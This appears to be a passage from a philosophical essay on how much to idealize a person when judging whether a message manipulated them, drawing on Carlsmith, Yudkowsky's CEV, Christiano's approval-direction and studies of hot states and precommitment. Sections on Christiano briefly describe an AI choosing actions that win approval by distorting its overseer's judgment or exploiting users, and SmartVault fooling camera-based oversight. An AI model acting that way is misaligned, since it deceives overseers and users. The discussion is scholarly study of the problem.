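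Murphy suggested that a theory that required less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. People compare ice creams, jobs and cities without perfect knowledge, and their comparisons are often good enough to act on. If several equally well-informed versions of a person would recommend different lives, perhaps those lives have no ranking. Railton allowed for something close to this when he wrote that several sets of wants might tie for best. Noggle himself proposes basing a person's good on the central concerns that make them who they are, so that idealization would stop before it turned them into someone else.

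The reflective endorsement test can fairly easily require less than full information, because most messages don't affect the course of a person's whole life. The woman with the suspect neighbour can hear his side of the story and remain recognizably herself. The objections from Sobel and Rosati still apply to inputs that would profoundly change someone, such as a recruiter's pitch for a monastery. That person may endorse their choice whether they joined or stayed away, and in either case can't fully imagine being the person who chose otherwise.

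Velleman's objection applies even to small choices. Facts have to be presented in some form, whether a sentence, a number or a picture, and different forms of the same facts can move a person differently. A resident deciding whether to support closing a street to cars might see a table of accident rates or a photograph of one accident, and both may be accurate. Brandt asked for vivid representation, which seems to favour the photograph, but a photograph of the shopkeeper who will lose his business is also vivid. The facts don't determine how they should be presented, so a skilled manipulator can influence the choice considerably without lying.

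The best answer may be to vary the presentation and trust only the verdicts that stay the same. Railton relied on something similar when he argued that we have fairly definite ideas about how a person's desires would change if they learned one more fact, and that we might reach A+ by adding facts one at a time. This works only if the order of the facts doesn't affect the final result, which he called "a big 'if'." If a resident supports the closure after seeing the table first but opposes it after seeing the photograph first, they have no single reflective judgment about it. The test then gives no result, so it can't produce a complete list of exploits.

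### Enoch's watch

All of this assumes that a better-informed verdict is worth having. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why someone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires. He starts with the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on your watch, and a well-kept watch tracks it more reliably. But if the reading on your watch determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong, and you would not have that reason to replace the battery.

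Enoch's targets are theories on which a person's responses determine what is valuable for them, as the watch determines the time in the imaginary world. If informed desires are better because they track what is good for the person more reliably, then the desires didn't create that good. If they don't track anything, the preference for informed desires looks arbitrary. The same problem arises for the woman and the video. If her attitudes settle what she should value, it is hard to see why her attitude next Tuesday should count for more than the one she has tonight.

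Enoch considered other ways to defend the improvements. One is that a theory that uses informed desires gives more believable answers in cases like the doomed marriage. He thought this wasn't enough to support a theory, because many others could be built to give the same answers. A defender could also point out that people try to imagine an option fully before deciding, and trust themselves more once they have. Enoch replied that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

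Some philosophers hold that everyday thinking about value is confused, and propose informed desire as a cleaned-up replacement for it. Enoch conceded that his argument did not count against this defence. Sobel thought the concession took away much of the argument's strength. He counts Lewis, Brandt, Bernard Williams and Railton among those who offered their theories as replacements of this kind.

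Sobel also tried to answer the challenge directly, using the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organizers might have the taster clean their palate between samples, come equally hungry to each one, and take the flavours in varying order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't ruin whichever comes first. They can design all this without knowing or caring which flavour will win, because each precaution is there to show the taster what eating that ice cream is like. The procedure, like an ordinary watch, has an independent fact to get right, which is how each ice cream tastes to the taster, but which flavour is best for the taster still depends on the taster's response to that experience.

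Sobel argued that a desire formed without that knowledge is in a sense directed at something else. The woman wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, and no such marriage is available. Information therefore has a special role even for someone who thinks that desires alone make things good, because it connects the desire to its actual object. He added that someone rigging a theory to produce the answers they already believed would be unlikely to choose an advisor whose opinions nobody can work out.

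Enoch had also claimed that actual desires are the natural starting point, because only those desires connect a person to their own good. Sobel thought this was clearly too strong. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't find it alienating to hear about a dish they had never thought of wanting. The title of Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, suggests he was not persuaded.

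Sobel's reply gives a good reason to supply information, but no separate reason to prefer calm, coherence or a long period of thought, which people usually include in the idealization. On his account, these matter only if they help a person see what an option is like. He accepted that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. This is an odd position for him, because his 1994 article had argued that nobody could have a perfect forecast of every life open to them. He acknowledged that objection but put off answering it. The two articles can probably both be right about a modest set of options, where a rough forecast is enough.

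The reply also explains why the two versions of the test require different information. Under the influence version, the editing of the video is part of what the woman is judging, while under the verdict version it matters only as a clue to how far she can trust what the video shows about her neighbour.

### Whether reflection detects an exploit or makes it one

Railton thought the advisor's opinion indicates what is in a person's interest but doesn't determine it. Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of facts about his body, his tastes and his situation, which Railton calls the reduction basis. Lonnie-Plus wants clear fluids for him because of those same facts. Railton compares this to a sample of uranium that has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. An ideally informed physicist would put the probability at one fifth, but the physicist's judgment doesn't make it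 one fifth. The effects of the reduction basis can also be seen without any advisor. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless.

On a view like this, reflection is a fallible way to detect exploits. Nadia might reflect sincerely and at length on the poker invitation and still get it wrong, just as Lonnie might convince himself that milk is good for him. Other evidence could then count against her verdict, such as how she sleeps on Sunday nights or whether she still sees her sister. Improving the conditions of reflection makes sense because it makes reflection more reliable. The drawback is that someone who knows enough about Nadia could in principle be right that a message exploited her even when she sincerely denies it. Most people would want very good evidence before accepting that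 from a stranger, especially a poker company.

If reflection makes something an exploit, Nadia can't be wrong in this way. Once someone has fixed the baseline and the idealization, whatever she would conclude under them is the answer. But the choice of idealization then matters much more, a problem Carlsmith takes up in *On the limits of idealized values*. A poker company that adopts Brandt's procedure and clears its invitation has not made a mistake about any fact of exploitation. Its critics would have to argue on some other ground, such as fairness to the people who can't stop playing, that it picked a bad standard.

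Sobel's position falls between these. He holds that the facts about what an option is like exist before anyone reflects, and a person can get them wrong, but once she knows them, no further fact makes what she wants correct or incorrect. If the company gave Nadia false figures for the average player's losses, her reflection failed and she should reflect again with the right ones. Suppose instead that Nadia and another lonely player receive the same invitation, learn the same accurate facts and imagine the evening equally well, but Nadia rejects the invitation's effect on her while the other player is glad of it. On Smith's theory, one of them must have reasoned badly, unless some difference in their circumstances explains the disagreement. Sobel's position allows both to be right, so the same message was an exploit for Nadia and an ordinary invitation for the other player.

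## Choosing how much to idealize

Nadia's verdict on the poker invitation may depend on how long she thinks about it, what she learns first and whom she talks to. Those conditions make up the idealization. The reflective endorsement test has no result until someone has chosen them, and a message that passes under one idealization can fail under another.

### What each setting does

The most obvious choice is how long the person gets to think. Suppose a charity sends Tomas an argument that he owes far more to distant strangers than he has been giving, and he doubles his donation. An hour later he still agrees. After a month of reading, he finds an objection and wishes he had kept the money. After a year, he finds a good reply to the objection and is glad he gave. The argument counts as an exploit if the idealization allows a month, but not if it allows an hour or a year. Enoch's challenge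 applies here because, if no independent fact determines what Tomas owes, it is hard to say why he should stop thinking at any particular point.

Proposals vary widely in how much reflection they call for. Christiano preferred a few hours of reflection at a desk as the basis for rating an AI's actions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes another of his proposals, in which a mathematical model of one human brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good, and an AI adopts whatever goal that brain arrives at.

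The choice of facts matters as much. A shopper buys a cheese because of an advertisement, unaware that the maker ripens the rind with live, harmless mites. If she learns only about price, taste and health, she stays content. If she learns everything, including what the mites look like under a microscope, she may never want the cheese again, and the advertisement would then count as an exploit. Limiting her to the relevant facts requires a way to decide which facts are relevant, a problem Joe Carlsmith raises in *On the limits of idealized values*. If a fact is relevant whenever it would change her mind, then the mites' appearance is relevant.

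People may judge the same influence differently when they are calm than when they vividly imagine what is at stake. One of Carlsmith's examples is Denny, who is about to buy a grand piano although he knows that the same $10,000 would probably save several lives through an anti-malaria charity. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would donate. Suppose a film about a bereaved family moves him to donate, where a plain letter would not have. A week later, when he is calm, he may feel that the film manipulated him, which would make it an exploit under this test. But if the idealization requires him to keep the family vividly in mind, he endorses the gift. Carlsmith asks why calm judgments should count rather than those made with strong feeling.

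In the case of Francene, the test's result depends on her reasoning skill. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she holds a ticket to Los Angeles, a travel agent can charge her to swap it for one to San Francisco, then one to New York, then one to Los Angeles again. She has then paid three times and is back to her original ticket. If she considers each swap separately, she may endorse all three, however long she thinks. Carlsmith supposes that if she noticed how she was losing money, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. She would then reject only the third swap, so under this test only the third offer was an exploit.

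Other people can change a verdict too. The woman who distrusts her neighbour may reach one conclusion after talking to his friends and another after talking to a sister who never liked him. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal about the aims of a very powerful AI, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against working out what a person would become alone in a padded cell, because people shape each other and some of that influence makes them kinder. He also thought that some social influences, such as trash-talk television, might not belong in the process. Somebody therefore has to decide which social influences count as improvements.

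The most drastic idealization changes the mind itself. Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, has a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail, and wishes she didn't. Suppose someone sends her a cruel story about the co-worker, and she enjoys it and passes it on. If her desires stay the same, she may have no regrets after thinking about it for a week. If the idealization removes the desires she wishes she didn't have, she will be ashamed of what the story led her to do.

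These settings seem to do more than help people avoid mistakes about how to get what they want. Carlsmith lists eight cases that make idealization attractive, and thinks that only one clearly involves just this kind of mistake. In that case, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, and he only needs to learn that the puppy is a robot with no feelings. In the other cases, the idealization has to settle a conflict inside the person or decide which of their attitudes to trust, and facts alone may not be enough for that.

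### Mind-hacking and insight

The test can't allow every kind of reflection except reflection that includes manipulation. That would require knowing in advance which inputs are manipulative, and the test is supposed to define manipulation of judgment.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you consider yourself an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. It may be a kind of brainwashing, or it may show a better way to live that you don't yet appreciate. After reading it, you would say the second, but you would be judging by the values the book gave you, much as the gratitude of Frankfurt's willing addict may result from what someone did to him. Your idealization endorses egoism if it includes reading the novel, but excluding the novel means leaving out an accurate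 and well-argued book because you disliked where it led.

He considers one sign that might separate the two, which is whether the technique would have worked with any content. An orator or a pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything is a suspicious source of beliefs. The sign is of some use in ordinary cases. Software that catches Nadia on lonely Sunday evenings could probably draw her to a dating service or a religion as easily as to a poker table, which is a reason to doubt that she responded to anything good about poker.

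It fails as a definition, though, for reasons that Carlsmith himself gives. People love their home town and family largely because they grew up with them, and would have loved others just as much had they grown up with those instead, yet few would call that mind-hacking. Some messages, perhaps including the egoist novel, might also take over a mind because of their particular content, so that no other message could replace them. And people usually object to an orator who can prove anything because his success has no connection with the truth, but that objection is much weaker for questions of value if there is no independent truth about them.

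A person's own experiences raise the same problem. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce intense bliss, whose users regularly come to regard time in them as the highest good. They work through the same sort of brain reward as travel or good food, only more strongly. A user's endorsement could come from addiction, or from knowledge that nobody can get without using the machine. Sobel's reason for supplying information was that it shows people what an option is like, but here finding that out may itself change their values.

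### A procedure that doesn't depend on the person's approval

Carlsmith questions a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, on which something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would have certain attitudes toward it after idealization. The "because" means that these attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than merely detecting a value that was already there. If people's values were written down in one place, as a simple robot's might be, we could read them off without idealizing. Carlsmith thinks human values are too tangled for that, so the idealization procedure has to produce the answer. He considers justifying the procedure by the person's actual attitudes, by their idealized ones, or without reference to their attitudes.

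Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that needs no one's approval. A person who knows everything has no reason to delay a decision in case they learn something new. But nobody could know that much and remain an ordinary human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, and can't explain why to the ordinary Joe, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

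Perhaps it would, but Joe can't tell whether he is hearing from his wiser self or from a stranger who started out as him. Carlsmith compares this to deciding whether to put down an old dog. People wouldn't consult a godlike mind grown from the dog's brain, and it isn't obvious why they should treat their own case differently. One reader of his essay would trust an improved self only within the bounds of human evolution, and expected things to go wrong beyond them.

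The order in which a resident learns things could reverse their verdict on the street closure. It could also leave two less godlike versions of the same person with the same information but different values. Carlsmith describes someone who meets Suzy, follows her to Delaware, reads the Stoics because she loves them and falls in with libertarians. Had he met someone else first, he might have read the same books later and thought little of them. Perfect information also wouldn't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. If nothing they know now can settle it, Carlsmith sees no reason why the missing facts should.

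Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a more detailed procedure meant to resolve such conflicts. A person starts with their considered judgments, which are the moral judgments they hold with confidence and did not form while frightened, upset or standing to gain. They look for general principles that would account for those judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise one or the other until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls's starting filter would exclude the distrust the woman felt on the night she watched the frightening video. She could still come to distrust her neighbour, but only if a principle or a calmer judgment supported it.

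Two careful people can apply this method to the same conflict and revise different beliefs. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. He can't consistently hold all three views. Giovanni would give up the view that the cases don't differ, but someone who valued simple principles more highly might give up the view that buying the suit is acceptable. If a tailor's advertisement had persuaded each of them to buy a suit, Giovanni could endorse its influence on him, while the other person might reject it.

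The method does not determine how much weight simplicity should get against intuition. One suggestion is to use whatever balance works in physics or mathematics, where people can check the answers. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough, since idealizing subjectivism allows no independent truth about value that the balance could help people find.

### Letting the person choose

A subjectivist can instead let people choose their own idealization. If Tomas trusts what he thinks after a month with the books, then a month is the right amount for him. This respects him, and it explains why he should care about the result. Carlsmith's first worry is that people may be as torn about how to reflect as about everything else. Telling Tomas to settle this by his preferred method of reflection doesn't help if he is torn about which method he prefers, just as a group that disagrees about voting rules isn't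 helped by being told to vote on them by the best rule.

Watson's objection to Frankfurt also applies here. If Harriet chooses her own idealization, she will probably choose one without the sadistic desire, because she wishes to be rid of it. But that wish is also just one of her desires, and we don't yet have a reason to give it priority over the other.

Another consequence is that nobody can be wrong about how they ought to reflect. A member of a closed sect may sincerely trust only reflection guided by the sect's elders. Under his chosen idealization, the film that recruited him will probably never count as an exploit. An outsider who objects that the member would choose differently if he were better informed is appealing to the member's idealized attitudes.

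That is circular, because someone has to decide how to idealize him before anyone can know which idealization he would then prefer. Requiring that a procedure win the approval of the person who comes out of it doesn't help much, because almost any procedure can do this, including one chosen by the poker site. Carlsmith points out that anyone who could brainwash him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him describe the experience as seeing the light.

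Adding more checks doesn't settle how much to idealize, because wherever the process stops, a longer one might have caught another mistake. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years on each step of the reasoning. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

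He allows that the different procedures might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. Few of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much larger questions. The reflective endorsement test can use this agreement. If Francene rejects the third swap under every idealization that lets her notice the circle, it matters little which of them the researcher picks. But for Tomas and the charity, the choice changes the verdict, so an honest report would give the verdict for each length of time.

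Where the procedures disagree, Carlsmith thinks a person has to decide which of their possible selves to listen to, and that this decision partly creates their values. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. This seems right as advice, but it weakens the test's authority somewhat. If Nadia may overrule her own reflective judgment, she doesn't have to call the invitation an exploit just because she would reject its effect under some idealization.

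### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky made the most ambitious attempt to write the settings into one procedure. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A isn't really helping. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

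Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to humanity. A sufficiently powerful AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had matured together rather than alone. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough. Two further clauses require the AI to extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they would wish it to. People's own attitudes can therefore shape the procedure, and the procedure can even rewrite itself, so Carlsmith's worries about circularity apply. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, acknowledges that the goal involves recursion and that even terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

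The clause about who we wish we were has the same effect for Fred as Carlsmith's example has for Harriet. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his actual motive is hatred of Steve, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. If someone had talked Fred into the plan by feeding his hatred, their words would count as an exploit under the same extrapolation.

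Yudkowsky proposed rough measures of how far such reasoning can be trusted. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when a man would reject a banana if he got one but complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible, as Joe does with the mirrored machines.

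He thought that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate someone else's wishes beyond what that person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone else's good. A poker company that claims its customers would be grateful on reflection could hardly meet this standard while those customers were complaining.

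Yudkowsky also wanted distant selves to have more power to forbid than to command. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, a very distant self's approval should do little to clear a suspect message, but its rejection would be some reason not to send it. That rejection would be only weak evidence that the message exploited anyone, because Galaxy Joe might reject most of what ordinary Joe enjoys, including puppies.

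The requirement of coherence limits what the AI may do. Yudkowsky, quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, did not assume that a person's extrapolated wishes would be coherent. If they could settle in several different places, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing between them. Arbital gives the example of a person whose preferences among three pizza toppings run in a circle, like Francene's among cities. One could tell them about the circle and ask what they would like done about it. If the answer varied wildly with the wording of the explanation, one could let them choose their own toppings and just make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous.

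People's extrapolated values might not agree, which is a standing criticism of the proposal. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also records that Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it didn't separate how a friendly AI should begin from what would make a good place to live. Disagreement between people is less of a problem for the reflective endorsement test, which applies to one person at a time, but that person's possible selves may still disagree.

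### Knowing what the AI knows

Christiano tried to avoid extreme idealization by asking people to judge an AI's next action instead of a whole possible world. *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good Christiano would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. He thought that people would have to become radically different and wiser to judge a future that might last billions of years. But an overseer rating an AI's next action needs to know what the AI knows "and nothing more", as he put it in *Abstract approval-direction*.

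His example also has two boxes and a diamond, but here the AI doesn't know which box holds the diamond. Suppose its evidence makes box A 70% likely. A human overseer with the same evidence approves of taking A, so the AI takes A. Now suppose the overseer would keep reflecting until they discovered where the diamond was, and would then approve of taking that box. The AI still has to predict their verdict from its own evidence. It thinks there is a 70% chance they would approve of A, so it takes A again, and the extra reflection doesn't change its choice.

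It does matter if the overseer knows less than the AI. If they lack one of its clues and think B is more likely, they will approve of B, and the AI will take B against its own evidence. The overseer therefore needs at least as much evidence and thinking time as the AI, including all the evidence the AI has. Having more doesn't help in this example, and it could even do harm in a case like the bridge that might collapse, where the overseer's ratings didn't reflect the stakes.

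For messages, this suggests that a useful limit on the facts is what the sender knew. Nadia would need to know what information the poker software had about her, including that it had chosen Sunday because she was lonely then. This limit excludes little when the sender has a great deal of information. An AI that has learned from much of the world's text has information about the cheese mites and about most other things that might put a shopper off cheese. A system that finds its messages by trial and error may instead have too little information. It could detect that a sentence works but not why, so sharing its information would not tell Nadia what she had responded to.

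The diamond example also assumes that everyone agrees on what to look for. Suppose instead that box A contains a place in a monastery and box B a weekend of poker, and that the AI knows this and is trying to give Fred the one he would approve of on reflection. Fred can learn everything the AI knows about the boxes in a few seconds, but he may still choose differently when he is calm, after a year's thought, or after an evening with his sister. Christiano's standard limits the facts and sets a minimum time, but it doesn't specify other conditions, such as Fred's mood or whom he talks to.

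Even limiting the idealization to facts may not be possible. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI called SmartVault that guards a diamond by carrying out plans too complicated for people to follow. People can judge whether the predicted camera picture looks good, but they can't tell whether the diamond is safe or only appears to be. Knowing everything SmartVault knows might require a large idealization.

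Christiano saw several of these difficulties. In practice he expected to rely on perhaps a week of reflection, helped by AI assistants, and called it a big open question whether this would leave people well enough informed. He also noted that an AI might select actions so well suited to winning approval that merely looking at them would distort a person's judgment. He expressed a milder worry in *In defense of maximization*, where he said he would feel more comfortable with systems that did not use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

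### Small steps that approve the next

Another way to limit the problem is to choose the idealization in stages. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next." The commenter was very probably Christiano, because Carlsmith's reply praises a 2012 post by the commenter that sketched such a process in detail, and *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) set one out in April of that year. The first steps would remove obvious obstacles to good judgment, such as the threat of catastrophe. People in that better position would then choose the next improvement.

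*Approval directed agents* applies the same idea to the people who oversee an AI. Simple overseers begin with simple agents, and both become more capable together. Christiano wrote that this should work as long as the early overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognize an improvement. Small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and each new overseer has better assistants than the last. Joe also doesn't have to evaluate galaxy Joe, because he only has to decide whether to trust someone slightly better informed than he is.

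A chain of approvals can still end somewhere the starting person would reject. Suppose a man gives 10% of his income to charity. At every stage he approves of becoming someone who gives 5 percentage points more, but at the start he would be appalled to become someone who gave over 40%. Seven steps take him to 45%. A different first step might have started a chain that he also approved of at every stage, but that ended with him giving nothing.

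This doesn't prove that the chain went wrong. The man at the end may say that he has learned what his money can do, and that his earlier self was horrified out of ignorance. Unless some independent fact settles how much he should give, the approval along the chain and the starting man's rejection are judgments by the same person under different idealizations, and the proposal gives no rule for choosing between them.

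One remedy is to require the starting person to approve of the final verdict as well as the first step. A rough test, based on Yudkowsky's measure of distance, is whether they would agree with that verdict once someone had explained it. A strict veto would block some good changes that look bad at the start. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligent AI to aim for glorious deaths in battle, and who would want some way for later reflection to correct them. A weaker rule could treat the starting person's objection as a reason to stop and examine the chain, especially if other chains from the same start lead to different verdicts.

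The commenter expected the proposal to lose much of its value once the most urgent problems were dealt with, leaving hard questions about which idealizations were best. They also thought even the early steps involved value judgments, because a person is not a single coherent entity and an early change can strengthen some desires at the expense of others. Carlsmith agreed that the method was a useful guide and was willing to defer to it over his present self.

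His own preferred advisor is also fairly ordinary. He imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is and can't alter its own mind. He trusts the ghost more because of these limits. When he imagines it making copies of itself, founding a civilization and building galaxy-sized brains, he starts to lose confidence in its values.

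For most messages the chain can be short, and the woman who watched the video would probably approve of every step before she started. The egoist novel is harder because it changes the reader who has to approve the steps. Someone who has just finished it may choose quite different next steps than they would have the day before.

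## Which moment of a person gets to endorse

The egoist novel is an unusual case, but people also change their minds about ordinary events. Suppose Nadia joins the poker table on Sunday night and is glad she was invited. On Monday, short of sleep and money, she wishes she hadn't been. A year later she has married a man she met at the table, and she is glad again. Each verdict comes from a different time-slice, meaning a person at one moment, with the preferences they hold then. The reflective endorsement test lets a later verdict overrule the first, but Nadia's two later verdicts conflict.

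### Hot and cold states

The economist George Loewenstein has studied how conditions such as hunger, fear and sexual arousal change what people want. A person in such a condition is in a hot state, and otherwise in a cold state. People in one state find it hard to imagine what they will want in the other, which Loewenstein calls an empathy gap. After a huge dinner, for example, a person may say they will skip breakfast, then wake up hungry and eat it.

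Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured the gap with free snacks. They asked 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery in a week, either fruit or junk food such as chocolate bars and crisps. They told people what time the snack would arrive and used that time to vary hunger, since most people are full just after lunch and hungry by late afternoon. A week later they came back and let everyone choose again. The table shows the share of each group of 50 that chose junk food. The last column follows from the rates at which people switched, to within about a percentage point.

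| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Junk food, chosen ahead | Junk food, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People did allow for their future hunger, choosing junk food in advance 30 to 34 percentage points more often when they expected to be hungry. But being hungry at the time of choosing also raised those choices by 18 to 22 points, although that hunger would be long gone when the snack arrived. This empathy gap appeared in both directions.

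The change between the two visits was larger. Of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit, about 70 switched to junk food, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. An empathy gap can't explain all of this, because people also switched in the groups that were equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions. Read and van Leeuwen compared these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the desire is, but are willing to demand self-control only of their future selves.

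Some people felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, and the researchers reminded them that they could have anything, which may have encouraged switching. The researchers also didn't ask anyone the next day which choice they preferred. The experiment therefore shows that people's choices changed between the two moments, but not which choice was right.

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, studied a stronger state with a much smaller sample. They recruited 35 male students at Berkeley to answer questions privately on a laptop, either in their normal state or while sexually aroused. The main analysis compares the answers of the 24 men who responded in both states, on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, the men averaged 88 when calm and 69 when aroused.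 Asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, they averaged 20 when calm and 45 when aroused. Arousal made no clear difference to their answers to four other questions, most of them about the risks of sex and whom to trust, so the men seem to have still known the dangers but cared less about them.

Twelve of the men answered three times, first calm, then aroused, then calm again at least a day later. Their two sets of calm answers were statistically indistinguishable. If they had learned something about themselves while aroused, the second set should have moved toward the aroused answers. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small shift, but the result gives reason to doubt that a calm person remembers what being aroused was like.

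These are answers to hypothetical questions. Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledged that they had not observed any behaviour, and that arousal might have made the men more willing to admit their feelings. They suspected that the aroused answers better predicted what men do when aroused, but had no way to check.

Imhoff and Schmidt's *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal* suggested that distracted men pressing keys at random near the middle of the scale could also have produced this pattern, since the calm men's answers to the relevant questions averaged about 36 and the aroused men's about 53. In two laboratory experiments, 84 and 86 students of both sexes listened to erotic or neutral stories. Arousal raised agreement with the sexual questions by roughly half to nine-tenths of a standard deviation, in women as well as men. It had no effect on questions about other kinds of disinhibited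 behaviour, which random answers should also have changed. But these figures exclude people whose reported arousal didn't match the story they had heard. With everyone included, the effect in the second experiment was no longer statistically significant (p = .11). A later thesis, *Love on the Brain*, also found a smaller effect than the original. Arousal probably does change what people say they would do, but by less than the 2006 figures suggest.

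### Tying oneself to the mast

People who expect to change their minds can limit their later choices in advance, which economists and philosophers call precommitment. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. Jon Elster made the story the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), where he treated self-binding as an indirect way for people who know they will be irrational to get the results of rationality. Thomas Schelling collected everyday versions, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed. Read and van Leeuwen point out that Ulysses has no empathy gap, because he knows what he will want and wants to prevent himself from getting it.

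Read and van Leeuwen give a numerical example of a predictable reversal. Suppose an apple gives a person 25 units of satisfaction when they eat it and 200 later, in better health. A chocolate bar gives 100 when they eat it and 100 later. The person has present bias, so they give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Here they count everything after the present moment at half its value, a factor usually written β.

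- On the day, the apple is worth 25 + ½ × 200 = 125, and the chocolate 100 + ½ × 100 = 150. They take the chocolate.
- A week ahead, both parts of each snack lie in the future. The apple is worth ½ × 225 = 112.5, and the chocolate ½ × 200 = 100. They plan on the apple.

The snacks haven't changed, and the person has learned nothing. A week ahead, a person who foresees the reversal would give up as much as 12.5 units to make the chocolate unavailable. Someone with the same bias who doesn't foresee it would give up nothing, because they expect to eat the apple anyway. Demand for commitment should therefore come from people who have a self-control problem and know it. If it does, taking up a commitment is good evidence that the preference a person has when planning should count as their own.

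Some field evidence fits this view. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered bank customers in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. About 28% accepted, and women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to accept. A year later, savings had grown substantially more among customers who had received the offer than in a control group. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which they would forfeit their deposits if they failed a urine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those in a control group.

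The best-known study of the subject was retracted on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. In the study, published in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that students would set themselves binding deadlines, and that proofreaders with evenly spaced deadlines did far better than those with a single deadline at the end. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment and found that deadlines made a negligible difference. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined the original data file. Of the 20 people with only the final deadline, 18 had made exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on each of three documents. They concluded that someone had tampered with the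 data or fabricated them.

In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that his records and memory were not sufficient to answer the questions about them. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked for the retraction. He distinguishes people's demand for commitments from the benefit of the commitments in these experiments, and says Hyndman and Bisin replicated only the demand. The analysis of the data from the 2002 deadlines study gives no evidence about the 2006 arousal study, although Ariely is an author of both and the later paper cites the earlier one in support of self-insight.

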